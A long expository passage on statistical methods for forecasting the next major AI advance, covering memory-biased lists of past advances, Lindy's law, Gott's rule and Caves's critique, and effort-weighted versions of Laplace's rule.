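Suppose a list keeps exactly one event from each doubling of age, at 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 years ago. The gaps between events are 32, 16, 8 and 4 years, so each is half the one before. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 4 years, and the series ends today. A forecaster who made such a list on any other date would find that the series ended on that date, because the ages are measured from when the list is made.

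A simulation shows how strongly this could affect Ruth's test. It places 19 advances at random over the 69 years to 2026, so that the true rate is constant, and then deletes some of them. Every advance from the last five years stays on the list, and an older one stays with probability 5/a, where a is its age in years, so an advance from 50 years ago has a 10% chance of being remembered. The results below are averages over many runs.

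| Years before the end of 2026 | Advances that happened | Advances still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 20 to 40 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 to 69 | 8.0 | 0.7 |

The final list has about five entries, like Alexander's. In runs that leave exactly five entries, U averages about 1.8, and about 60% of those runs pass the 5% threshold. Ruth's list has a U of 1.75. Forgetting alone could produce the acceleration she sees, even if major advances have arrived at a constant rate since the 1950s.

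The size of the effect depends on how quickly people forget. If people forgot no advances from the last 20 years and older ones stayed on the list with probability 20/a, the average U for a five-entry list would be only 0.9. Nobody has measured how quickly people forget AI advances, so the simulation shows only that forgetting is another possible explanation for Ruth's evidence.

The long gap in her list contains some obvious candidates. Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, became widely known through a 1986 paper, and developers still use it to train language models. The LSTM dates from 1997. Adding these two to Alexander's list lowers U from 1.75 to 1.44 and raises the p-value to 0.07. Someone making a list in 1998 would probably have included both.

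Comparing today's lists with older ones is a better check than arguing over individual entries. If people have been forgetting advances at a constant rate, the advances on a list made in 1990 should get closer together towards 1990, and many of the later ones should be missing from lists made today. If progress has really sped up, lists made in different decades should mostly agree about the years they both cover.

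### Longer records of innovation

Other researchers have looked for acceleration in much longer series. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. His sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the biochemist Paul Boyer.

To measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world, Theodore Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, which makes the added complexity inversely proportional to the gap that follows. In this method, "the growth of complexity has peaked" means the same as "the gaps have stopped shrinking".

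Modis fitted two curves to the result. In the exponential one, gaps shrink by a constant factor, as in Ruth's extrapolation. In the logistic one, they shrink, reach a minimum and then lengthen again. The logistic curve, which peaked around 1990, fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% compared with 30% for the exponential. But 30% is far too high to rule out the exponential curve. Modis also argued against the exponential curve on common-sense grounds, because it put every future milestone less than 26 years away.

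Two features of the data weaken the comparison. Modis grouped the dates into time buckets that grow longer further into the past, choosing the buckets so that each would hold one cluster. This builds some of the shrinking into the milestones before any curve is fitted. Also, of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and it was too coarse to help much. The recent dates, which matter most in choosing between the curves, came largely from Modis's own list.

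Two decades later, Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* compared both curves with actual events. The exponential curve had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. The logistic curve put the next milestone at around 2033.

Modis's most recent list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), reduces human history to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire and ending with a cluster of AI, big data and social media dated to 2023. That last milestone came 28 years after the previous one, the internet and genome sequencing in 1995. The exponential curve had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic curve 38, so the logistic curve was closer, with an error of 10 years rather than 15.

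In the new paper, Modis fits another logistic curve and expects the next milestone around 2050, possibly a mixture of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He reports a high R² of 0.98, but the last few points largely determine that figure because the fitted complexity values run from 1/400,000 for fire to 1/28 for the internet. The last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis thinks they show the shrinking slowing down, but someone who expected acceleration could point out that the latest gap is the shortest of all.

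In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner avoided the problem of small numbers by counting 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a published history of science and technology. He divided the yearly count by world population, and the fitted curve peaked in 1873. He also divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population, and that rate peaked in 1916. He concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit, or possibly the limits of the human brain, and had come about 85% of the way by 2004.

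Huebner measured innovations per person, but the length of the gaps depends on the total number of innovations. Putting world population into his formula gives a little over 20 important events a year in 1873, about 40 around 1980 and a little over 20 again in 2024. By his own curve, the gaps kept shrinking for about a century after the peak he reported. The later decline depends partly on how the compilers of the history treated recent decades. They listed 37 separate events from space shuttle missions, and Huebner thought this made him underestimate the decline. They may also have missed recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear, which would exaggerate the decline.

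Economists have studied a narrower group of major inventions, which they call basic innovations. According to a theory that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, these arrive in clusters and set off long waves of economic growth. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built a new yearly series from earlier ones and tested several definitions of clustering. They used Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a Poisson variable and estimates how its mean changes. The data supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion, in which innovations bunch together enough that the yearly counts vary more than a Poisson process would allow.

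de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, also used Poisson regression, on yearly counts from 1764 to 1976, and came to a more definite conclusion. They allowed the mean to rise and fall in regular waves, and their results suggest cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Five overlapping waves can follow a very irregular series, though, and the data cover only about three and a half cycles of the longest one. A forecaster would need to see these cycles predict innovations after 1976 before using them to date an advance in AI.

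Overdispersion matters for Ruth even if the cycles are not real. Kvaløy and Lindqvist recount that in 1974 the statisticians Peter Lewis and David Robinson got positive results from the Laplace test on data that could not contain a trend. This happened when the gaps varied more than they would in a Poisson process. A few events that bunch by chance near the end of the period can then look like a rising rate.

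Lewis and Robinson's correction divides U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. For a Poisson process this is 1, so the correction changes nothing. Alexander's five completed gaps have a mean of 13.2 years and a standard deviation of 16.9, a ratio of 1.28. Dividing by it lowers U from 1.75 to 1.37, with a one-sided p-value of 0.09. Kvaløy and Lindqvist also give a formula that accounts for the open gap, which gives a ratio of 1.06, a U of 1.65 and a p-value of 0.05. A real trend also makes gaps more varied, so the correction can hide the trend Ruth is looking for. Neither ratio is reliable, because a single 43-year gap supplies most of the variation.

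## Estimating the wait from the time since the last advance

Peter's method ignores the gaps between past advances, so he doesn't need Ruth's evidence for a trend. He needs only the nine and a half years since the transformer and a rule for turning that age into a forecast. He can use either Lindy's law or Gott's rule, which have separate histories but produce the same median.

### Where Lindy's law came from

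In 1964, the journalist Albert Goldman described in *The New Republic* how comedians met at night at Lindy's, a delicatessen near Broadway in New York, to discuss each other's careers. The comedians thought each performer had a limited stock of material, so one who appeared on television every week would soon run out, while one who kept to occasional specials could last for decades. This is nearly the opposite of what people now mean by Lindy's law, because it treats a lot of past exposure as a sign that a career will end soon.

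The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot gave the name Lindy's Law its modern sense in 1982: however much a person has produced so far, they will on average produce as much again. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) recounts the fable he used to illustrate it. In a cemetery for young poets and scholars, each monument shows half of a book, a column or a tool, and the groundskeeper tells visitors to take the halves literally.

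Nassim Taleb extended the law in 2012 to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, including technologies and ideas. If a book has been in print for forty years, Taleb expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more, he then expects another fifty. Applied to the transformer, this version would predict how long people will keep using it. Peter's question is different, because an equally large advance could arrive while transformers stay in use, just as deep learning stayed in use after the transformer arrived.

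The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar rule from a different argument. Caves quotes his account of visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that the date of his visit was not special, and told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and used it there to estimate how long the human species will last. The title refers to Copernicus because the argument assumes that the observer's position in time, like the Earth's position in space, is not special.

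### Deriving Gott's rule

Let T be the total length of the gap and t the part that has already passed. If today is a random moment in the gap, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The probability that it is at most x is therefore x.

For the gap to last at least another Y times its present age, T has to be at least (1 + Y)t. That is the same as saying that t/T is at most 1/(1 + Y), so

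Pr(T − t ≥ Yt) = 1 / (1 + Y)

The probability that the remaining time is between a and b times the present age follows by subtraction:

1 / (1 + a) − 1 / (1 + b)

Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives this general form, although its author objects to deriving precise probabilities from so little data. Setting a to 1/3 and b to 3, as Gott did at the Berlin Wall, gives a probability of 3/4 − 1/4, or one half. In most of his later work he used 1/39 and 39, which give 95%.

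A forecaster usually wants percentiles. The time s by which the next landmark has a probability p of arriving is

s = t × p / (1 − p)

The 25th percentile of the wait is then t/3, the median is t and the 75th percentile is 3t. For the transformer, these waits are about 3, 9.5 and 28.5 years, ending in early 2030, mid-2036 and mid-2055. The probability of an arrival within the next s years is s/(t + s), which is 9.5% for the next year.

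| Latest landmark | Age in years | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 71% |
| Test-time reasoning (2022 demonstration) | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 | 51% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9.5 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 28.5 | 34% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 48 | 24% |

The rows are forecasts of different events, since the last row gives the wait for an advance on the scale of deep learning. Every percentile is proportional to the age, so doubling the age doubles the whole forecast.

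Each year without a landmark moves Peter's median date two years later, because it adds a year to the age and another to the expected wait. If nothing has arrived by December 2028, the median will have moved from mid-2036 to mid-2040. This is consistent with his present forecast, which implies a median of mid-2040 if the next two years pass without an advance.

The upper percentiles are less useful. The 95th percentile is 19 times the age, or about 180 years for the transformer, which is more than twice as long as organised AI research has existed (about 70 years). Ord advises caution with extreme percentiles because the Lindy effect may hold only over a limited range of durations.

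### The geyser example

Astral Codex Ten explains the intuition with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think an eruption in the next hour very unlikely at the first (about one in 900 million by Gott's rule) and quite likely at the second (60/70, or 86%, by the same rule).

An older version has an astronaut land on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. The astronaut should expect a geyser that has been erupting for ten years to continue longer than one that started ten minutes ago. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, credits the example to the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find problems with some details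 of Gott's argument but defend the idea that greater age often makes a longer future more likely.

The example is convincing partly because geysers could differ greatly, and the time on the sign is evidence about which kind the visitor has found. The reasoning works less well for a familiar geyser such as Old Faithful, in Yellowstone National Park, which erupts roughly every hour and a half. If it last erupted 80 minutes ago, Gott's rule gives a median wait of another 80 minutes, but a park ranger would expect an eruption soon, because the wait gets shorter as the time since the last eruption grows. When Ruth says an advance is due, she treats AI research like Old Faithful, while Peter treats it like a geyser nobody has studied.

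### How a constant rate can produce Lindy's law

Ord works out what kind of distribution Lindy's law requires. If the median remaining time always equals the present age, the total duration follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. In a Pareto distribution, the probability of surviving falls as a power of time. For something that has already reached age t₀, the probability of reaching a later age t is

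S(t) = (t₀ / t)^α

When the exponent α is 1, the chance of reaching three times the present age is one third, and the chance of reaching four times is one quarter. A larger α means a shorter wait. If the median remaining time is always q times the age, then α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q).

This distribution has a falling hazard rate. Ord shows that the same distribution can arise when the true hazard is constant and the forecaster doesn't know what it is. The rate could also fall because advances become harder to find as the wait continues, for example if researchers use up the easier ideas first.

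His first example is Laplace's urn, which contains an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Somebody draws n balls, replacing each before drawing the next, and all are white. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Peter could count each full year without a successor to the transformer as a white ball. There have been nine, so the chance of a successor in the next year is 1/11, or 9.1%, close to the 9.5% from Gott's rule.

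In continuous time, suppose the hazard rate k could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with equal probability. Averaging the exponential survival curves over all these rates gives

S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is about 1/(Kt), which halves every time t doubles. If Peter sets K at one landmark a year, his median wait after nine and a half years is another nine and a half years. If he sets K at one every five years, the exponential term still matters and the median wait is 12.6 years.

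A case with only two possible rates shows why the estimate changes. Suppose that in 2017 Peter thought landmarks of this size arrived on average either once every two years or once every twenty, and gave each possibility a 50% chance, so his estimate of the rate was 0.275 a year. The probability of waiting nine and a half years without a landmark is 0.9% at the fast rate and 62% at the slow one. After such a wait he should give the fast rate a probability of only 1.4%. His estimate falls to 0.056 a year because he has learned more about the true rate, not because that rate has changed.

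In this example Peter's median wait can never exceed 13.9 years, because he has ruled out any rate below one landmark in twenty years. Ord points out that the Lindy effect eventually fades if the forecaster is sure that the rate is above some minimum. To keep using Lindy's law indefinitely, Peter has to allow for rates arbitrarily close to zero, and so accept that advances like the transformer could be extraordinarily rare.

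Under other mechanisms, the median wait is a different multiple of the age. For example, the hazard might grow in proportion to the time since the last landmark, perhaps because researchers gradually run out of ways to improve the transformer and turn to alternatives. If Peter knows this but not how large the hazard is, Ord's result gives an exponent of about 2 and a median wait of 0.41 times the age, or 3.9 years. The expected wait is still longer when the last landmark is older, even though the true hazard rises throughout.

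Taleb has suggested a mechanism in which something's robustness drifts randomly, and its life ends when the robustness falls to a minimum level. The transformer's lead over its best rival might behave like this. Ord gives the exponent for this case as 1/2, so the median remaining time is three times the age, or 28.5 years. To choose between 3.9, 9.5 and 28.5 years, Peter would need to know something about how successors arrive, which he can't learn from the transformer's age alone.

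### Empirical and epistemic Lindy effects

Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifespans of a group, from an epistemic one, which appears in a forecaster's reasonable estimates. Biologists can confirm by counting deaths that many insects and frogs show the empirical effect over much of their lives. Most die very young, so an animal that has survived for a while has, on average, more life ahead of it than a newly hatched one.

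A mixed group can also show the effect when none of its members does. An atom of a given radioactive isotope has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however old it is. But in a mixture of isotopes, the short-lived atoms tend to decay first, so the average remaining life of those left increases.

To show an empirical Lindy effect in AI, a forecaster would need many completed gaps between advances of similar size. Peter's list has two at most, so his claim has to be epistemic. Ord notes that experiments can't really refute such a claim, and that it is better to ask which combinations of prior beliefs, models and evidence produce the effect. Peter therefore has to defend his prior, meaning the probabilities he gave to different gap lengths before he knew how long the current gap had lasted.

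### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves argues that the random-moment argument does not justify Gott's predictions. In his 2008 paper, he accepts that Gott's rule holds for a phenomenon of unknown age. For example, about half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives. But if one of them turns out to be 60, nobody should conclude that she has an even chance of reaching 120. Predicting how long she will live requires using what is known about human lifespans.

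Once Peter knows that the gap has lasted t years, he can rule out every total length shorter than t. He has no reason to change the relative probabilities of the lengths that remain. If S is the survival function from his prior, the probability that the gap lasts at least another Y times its age is

S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)

Suppose Peter's prior gave equal chances to gaps of 5, 10, 12, 15 and 30 years. After nine and a half years, he can rule out the 5-year gap. The other four are still equally likely, and only the 30-year gap is longer than 19 years, so the probability that the gap will at least double is one quarter. Gott's rule would give one half. This calculation doesn't depend on whether Peter arrived at a random moment.

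Gott had also endorsed a derivation using Bayes's theorem. It starts with a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the gap's total length. This prior gives every doubling of T equal probability, so 10 to 20 years is as likely as 20 to 40. The derivation then multiplies the prior by another 1/T, because a random visitor to a longer gap is less likely to find it at any particular age. The result is proportional to 1/T² for all T above the present age, which gives Gott's rule.

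Caves found that this derivation leaves out a step. Suppose half of all gaps last 10 years and half last 40. A visitor who arrives on a random date is four times as likely to arrive during a long gap as during a short one. But the long gap also has four times as many years, so the visitor is equally likely to arrive in the ninth year of either kind. A visitor who learns that the gap is in its ninth year should therefore give even odds to the two lengths. The missing step is to multiply by T, because a visitor is more likely to arrive during a longer gap, and this cancels the second 1/T.

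With that correction, a 1/T prior gives no forecast at all, because the probabilities of the longer durations add up to infinity. Caves shows that a predictive version of Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T². This makes each doubling half as likely as the previous one, so a gap of 10 to 20 years is twice as likely as one of 20 to 40. The survival function is then proportional to 1/T, and the calculation above gives

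S((1 + Y)t) / S(t) = t / ((1 + Y)t) = 1 / (1 + Y)

The 1/T² prior is the only one that keeps the probabilities in the same form when the past and future durations are multiplied by the same factor. It suits a phenomenon whose time scale could as easily be minutes as centuries, which is why Caves limits Gott's rule to things with no identifiable time scale.

Peter can reach the same prior from an assumption about rates. Suppose landmarks form a Poisson process with an unknown constant rate λ, and he starts with a scale-invariant prior proportional to 1/λ, which favours no particular unit of time. For a given λ, the probability density for the last landmark having arrived t years ago is λe^(−λt). Multiplying the prior by this density gives weights proportional to e^(−λt), and averaging the chance of waiting at least s more years over those weights gives t/(t + s), which is Gott's rule. Peter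 can therefore defend the rule by saying that the rate is constant and that he has no idea how large it is, which is clearer than saying that today is a random moment.

Gott replied in 2007 that he uses a vague prior because he does not know the time scale, even if one exists. He also accepts that data on earlier cases can give more accurate estimates. The remaining dispute is mostly about partial knowledge. Caves concedes that it is often hard to express a time scale as a prior, but thinks it is always worth trying.

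### The bet on six old dogs

In 1999 Caves emailed his department at the University of New Mexico to ask about people's pet dogs, and put a notarised list of 24 dogs in his personnel file. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long. He gave Gott two-to-one odds to make the offer more attractive.

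If Gott's rule applied to these dogs, he would have had an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000 on each, with an expected gain of $3,000 across the six and an 11% (7/64) chance of losing money overall. According to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), Gott thought the bet was biased against his theory, and added, "I don't do bets." By June 2008 Caves had confirmed that all six dogs were dead, and Caves would have won all six bets.

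Gott objected that the oldest dogs are "special by definition". He said that the rule should work for a dog picked at random, or for all 24 together. Similarly, he would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. Caves replied that this restriction removes the rule's predictive power. The rule may hold for a group of dogs chosen without regard to age, but Gott had been using it to make predictions about individual things whose ages he knew.

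If Gott's restriction is right, it matters why Peter is asking about the transformer now. Someone who made this forecast in June 2017 because the transformer had just appeared would have chosen a date at the very start of the wait. If Peter is asking in 2026 because nine and a half years has begun to seem like a long time, he has chosen his date partly because the wait has been long. People rarely forecast the next major advance on a randomly chosen date.

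### Whether AI research has time scales

The time scales easily found in AI research, such as the life of a generation of chips, make it unlikely that somebody will conceive, test and scale up a successor within a few weeks. But they are little help in estimating how many attempts researchers will need, so they are weak evidence against a long wait.

The earlier gaps are more relevant. If we count only advances at least as large as the transformer, the gaps in Alexander's list are 43 years and 7 years. These differ by a factor of six, but they still make a typical gap of two weeks or two thousand years hard to believe. Peter therefore has some information about the time scale, though not enough to know what it is.

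In his 2000 paper, Caves proposed a hazard rate for cases like this:

λ(T) = (1/T) × (T/τ)^β

Here T is the age so far, τ is the suspected time scale, and β controls how much influence it has. A β of 0 gives Gott's rule. A β of 1 gives a constant rate of 1/τ, which makes the age irrelevant. Any value between them gives a hazard that falls with age but still depends on τ. With β equal to 1/2, the median remaining wait is

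t × [(1 + (ln 2)/2 × sqrt(τ/t))² − 1]

The table below applies this to the transformer, using each of the two earlier gaps and then their average as the time scale.

| Suspected time scale τ | Median wait with β = 1/2 | Median wait at a constant rate | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 6.5 years | 4.9 years | 9.5 years |
| 25 years | 13.7 years | 17.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 43 years | 19.2 years | 29.8 years | 9.5 years |

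Caves chose β = 1/2 only as an illustration, and there is no evidence that it is the right value for AI. But the table shows that a vague idea of the time scale can change the forecast by several years in either direction.

Gott's rule goes wrong when the rate is constant and known, because the age is then irrelevant. Caves gives the example of an atom that stays in an excited state for 20 minutes on average and entered that state 15 minutes ago. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the correct figure is e^(−3), or about 5%.

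If landmarks arrived at a known rate of 0.1 a year, the median wait for the next one would always be 6.9 years. Lindy's law instead sets the median wait equal to the time since the last landmark, here the transformer in 2017. A forecaster who used Lindy's law throughout would therefore have given too short a wait until 2024 and too long a wait since then.

If Ruth is right that the gaps are shrinking, Peter's median is too late. Suppose the rate has been doubling every ten years and will continue to do so, but Peter does not know how high it is. The rate over the past nine and a half years was then lower than it will be over the next nine and a half, so equal numbers of years do not represent equal chances of an advance. He can correct for this by applying Gott's rule to the expected number of landmarks instead of to years. With g as the growth rate, here (ln 2)/10 or 0.069 a year, the median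 wait s is the time in which the process expects as many landmarks as it did over the past t years:

e^(gs) − 1 = 1 − e^(−gt)

s = ln(2 − e^(−gt)) / g

For the transformer, this gives a median wait of 5.7 years, until the summer of 2032, almost four years earlier than Lindy's law predicts. The median would never exceed ten years, the time the rate takes to double, however long the gap became.

A falling rate would make Peter's median too early, and by much more. If the rate had been halving every ten years, the same formula with a negative g would give a median wait of 39 years and a 48% chance that no successor ever arrived. A successor might never arrive because, if the rate keeps halving, the expected total number of future landmarks is finite.

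## Using every past gap and counting research effort

Peter's Lindy estimate uses only the nine and a half years since the transformer and ignores the gaps between earlier advances. Those gaps are evidence about how often large advances arrive, and a forecaster who thinks the rate is constant has no good reason to discard them. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. Far more people work on AI now than in 2017, so a year today probably contains more attempts at a successor to the transformer than a year did then.

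### A rule that counts every landmark

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) starts from Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in S of T trials, the rule gives it a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) of happening in the next one. But time has no natural division into trials, and the result depends on the division chosen. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches one half, which is what Gott's rule gives.

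Their solution is to replace the trials with a Poisson process whose rate λ is constant but unknown. Start the clock at one landmark and run it for T years up to today, and suppose that S more landmarks arrive in that time. A completed gap of length x has the probability density λe^(−λx), and the chance that the open gap has lasted at least y years is e^(−λy). The gaps add up to T, so multiplying all these terms together gives

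λ^S × e^(−λT)

The next step is to multiply this by the scale-invariant prior, 1/λ, which Peter has already used to defend Gott's rule. The result, λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT), shows how much weight each possible rate deserves. At a given rate, the chance of no landmark in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the weights gives

Pr(no landmark within t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

and the median wait is

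T × (2^(1/S) − 1)

With S equal to 1, the first formula becomes 1/(1 + t/T), which is Gott's rule.

Alexander's list has five completed gaps in the 68.9 years since 1958. The median wait is 68.9 × (2^(1/5) − 1), or about 10 years. Starting from deep learning in 2010 leaves three completed gaps in 16.9 years and lowers the median to 4.4 years. Both medians are for any advance Alexander would list, including another like test-time reasoning. Peter's shorter list has three completed gaps since 1958, which gives a median of 17.9 years for an advance on the scale of the transformer. That is almost twice his Lindy estimate, mainly because it includes the 43 years before deep learning.

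Using more gaps also narrows the forecast. Gott's rule, applied to the transformer alone, puts the 95th percentile at 19 times the median, while using all five gaps puts it at 5.5 times the median, or 57 years. The mean is infinite under Gott's rule, but with two or more gaps it is T/(S − 1), which is 17 years for all five.

The formula uses only two facts about the past, S and T. If Alexander's gaps had come in the opposite order, growing from two years to 43, the forecast would be identical. Ignoring the order is correct if the rate is constant, but it means the rule cannot support Ruth's case, which depends entirely on the order.

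These calculations don't count the landmark that starts the clock in S, because a forecaster who chooses to start at a landmark is certain to find one there. Sevilla and Erdil handle this inconsistently. Chile had earthquakes of at least magnitude 8 in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Their worked example starts the clock in 2010 and uses an exponent of 2, which gives a 62% chance of another between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. Their summary table would add a notional extra event and use an exponent of 3, which gives a 77% chance. When they know only about the 2015 earthquake, they use an exponent of 1, since an exponent of 0 would mean that another earthquake never comes.

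Following their example, S here is the number of completed gaps, or 1 if there are none. This convention can give awkward results for short lists. If Peter adds only the gap between deep learning and the transformer to his Lindy estimate, S stays at 1 while T grows from 9.5 to 16.9 years, so his median rises to 16.9 years. Learning about a seven-year gap should not make him expect a longer wait. Counting the extra event would make S 2 and the median 7 years, which is more sensible. Once a list has five gaps, whether S includes the extra event matters much less.

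### Where to start the clock

The starting date matters more than the convention does. The table uses Alexander's full list throughout.

| Clock starts at | Completed gaps | Years to December 2026 | Median wait | Median with the extra event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The perceptron (1958) | 5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 4 | 59.9 | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 3 | 16.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
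| The transformer (June 2017) | 2 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Moving the start of Alexander's list from 1958 to 2010 removes 52 years but only two landmarks, and it raises the estimated chance of a landmark within about seven and a half years from 40% to 67%. The estimate for Chile's earthquakes depends much less on the starting date. Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another earthquake within the same length of time at 52% using the latest earthquake alone, 62% using the last three and 56% using fourteen going back to 1906.

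Ruth would say that the difference comes from a rising rate, and that old gaps no longer apply. She may be right, although the tests on her list were inconclusive. But if she starts in 2010 because landmarks became frequent then, she has selected the busy period and will overestimate the rate. It is safer to choose a start date without using the list. The Dartmouth workshop of summer 1956, which gave the field its name, is a natural choice. Nothing guaranteed a landmark on that date, so the perceptron now counts as an event. Six landmarks in 70.4 years give a median wait of 8.6 years for the next one.

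A recent start date also limits how far ahead the rule is useful. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the forecast covers a much longer period than the observations, so 17 years of data are of little use for forecasting as far as 2100.

### Measuring age in research effort

Suppose each unit of work has the same chance of producing the next landmark. Peter can then apply Lindy's law to effort, and his median estimate of the work still needed equals the work done since the last landmark.

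Let effort today be one unit a year, and suppose it has grown exponentially at a rate g. The work done in the a years since the last landmark is

∫₀ᵃ e^(−gu) du = (1 − e^(−ga)) / g

A constant chance per unit of effort makes the rate of landmarks rise with effort. If the growth continues, the median wait is therefore the one already derived for a rising rate:

s = ln(2 − e^(−ga)) / g

If effort has grown 20% a year, g is ln 1.2, or 0.182, and the nine and a half years since the transformer amount to only 4.5 years of work at today's level. The median wait is then 3.3 years, so the median date is spring 2030 instead of mid-2036.

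For a very old landmark, e^(−ga) is close to zero and the median approaches ln 2/g, or 3.8 years at 20% growth. At that rate, people have done half of all the work so far in the last 3.8 years, and in the next 3.8 years they will do as much as in all the years before. The forecast then depends almost entirely on g rather than on the age of the last landmark.

The value of g depends on whose effort Peter counts. *Position* (2025), a critique of the AI conference system, reports that the number of AI faculty at universities nearly doubled in a decade, and that papers per person also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year. Companies have grown much faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI laboratories has multiplied by about 2.3 each year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

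| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Median wait for a successor to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AI faculty | 7% | 5.7 years |
| Papers by AI faculty | 15% | 4.0 years |
| Peter's assumption | 20% | 3.3 years |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 130% | 0.8 years |

None of these measures is obviously right. Company headcounts include many people who sell products or keep data centres running, and twice as many papers may not contain twice as many good ideas.

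Compute has grown faster than university research. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018. At that pace, ln 2/g is about seven months. A forecaster who used this measure would have to assume that tripling the size of the largest run triples the chance of inventing something better. There is little reason to think so, since most of that compute went into making existing designs bigger.

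Even Peter's modest 20% growth rate leads to a strangely confident forecast. The 95th percentile of his wait falls from 180 years to 15, so he would be 95% sure of a successor by 2042. He would base that confidence on a date, a growth rate and the assumption that an hour of research is as likely to produce a landmark now as it was in 2017.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Peter's list gives some reason to doubt that the yield per unit of research effort is constant. If effort grows 20% a year, the gap between deep learning and the transformer took about 0.7 years of work at today's level. If nothing since 2017 counts as a major advance, the present gap has already taken 4.5 years of such work, or 6.3 times as much. When two gaps have the same chance of ending per unit of effort, the second takes at least r times as much effort as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). The chance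 of a gap at least this large is therefore 14%, which is only mild evidence against a constant yield. The evidence is stronger if effort has grown faster. If the right measure of effort had tripled every year, the present gap would have taken about 34,000 times as much effort as the last one, and a constant yield would be impossible to believe.

Alexander's longer list supports the same conclusion. Davidson prefers to estimate the number of AI researchers from a count of peer-reviewed papers, which grew by an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. If effort had grown at that rate since 1958, researchers would have done only 0.1% of all the work by the end of 1967. The chance that at least one of the five later landmarks would arrive that early is about 0.6%, yet the multi-layer perceptron did. Either landmarks now take more research effort, or people rate early work too highly because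 it came first.

Other fields show the pattern on a larger scale. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the number of researchers with the progress they made across various industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply in every case. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

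Some economists dispute this, arguing that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, or that inventions have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient (*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, 2026). The last objection would not help Peter much, since a successor to the transformer is the sort of disruptive invention that would be getting rarer.

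An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is 6.6% a year. If each AI researcher became less productive at that rate, 20% annual growth in effort would raise the rate of landmarks by only about 12.6% a year, and his estimate of the median wait would lengthen to 4.4 years.

In that calculation, the decline depends on the passage of time. But researchers use up the easy ideas, so a field that grows quickly should also run through them quickly. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and adopting Chinchilla scaling, neither of which AI developers can repeat. On this view, the chance of a landmark depends on the proportional increase in all the work done so far, so going from 100 researcher-years to 200 brings the same chance as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

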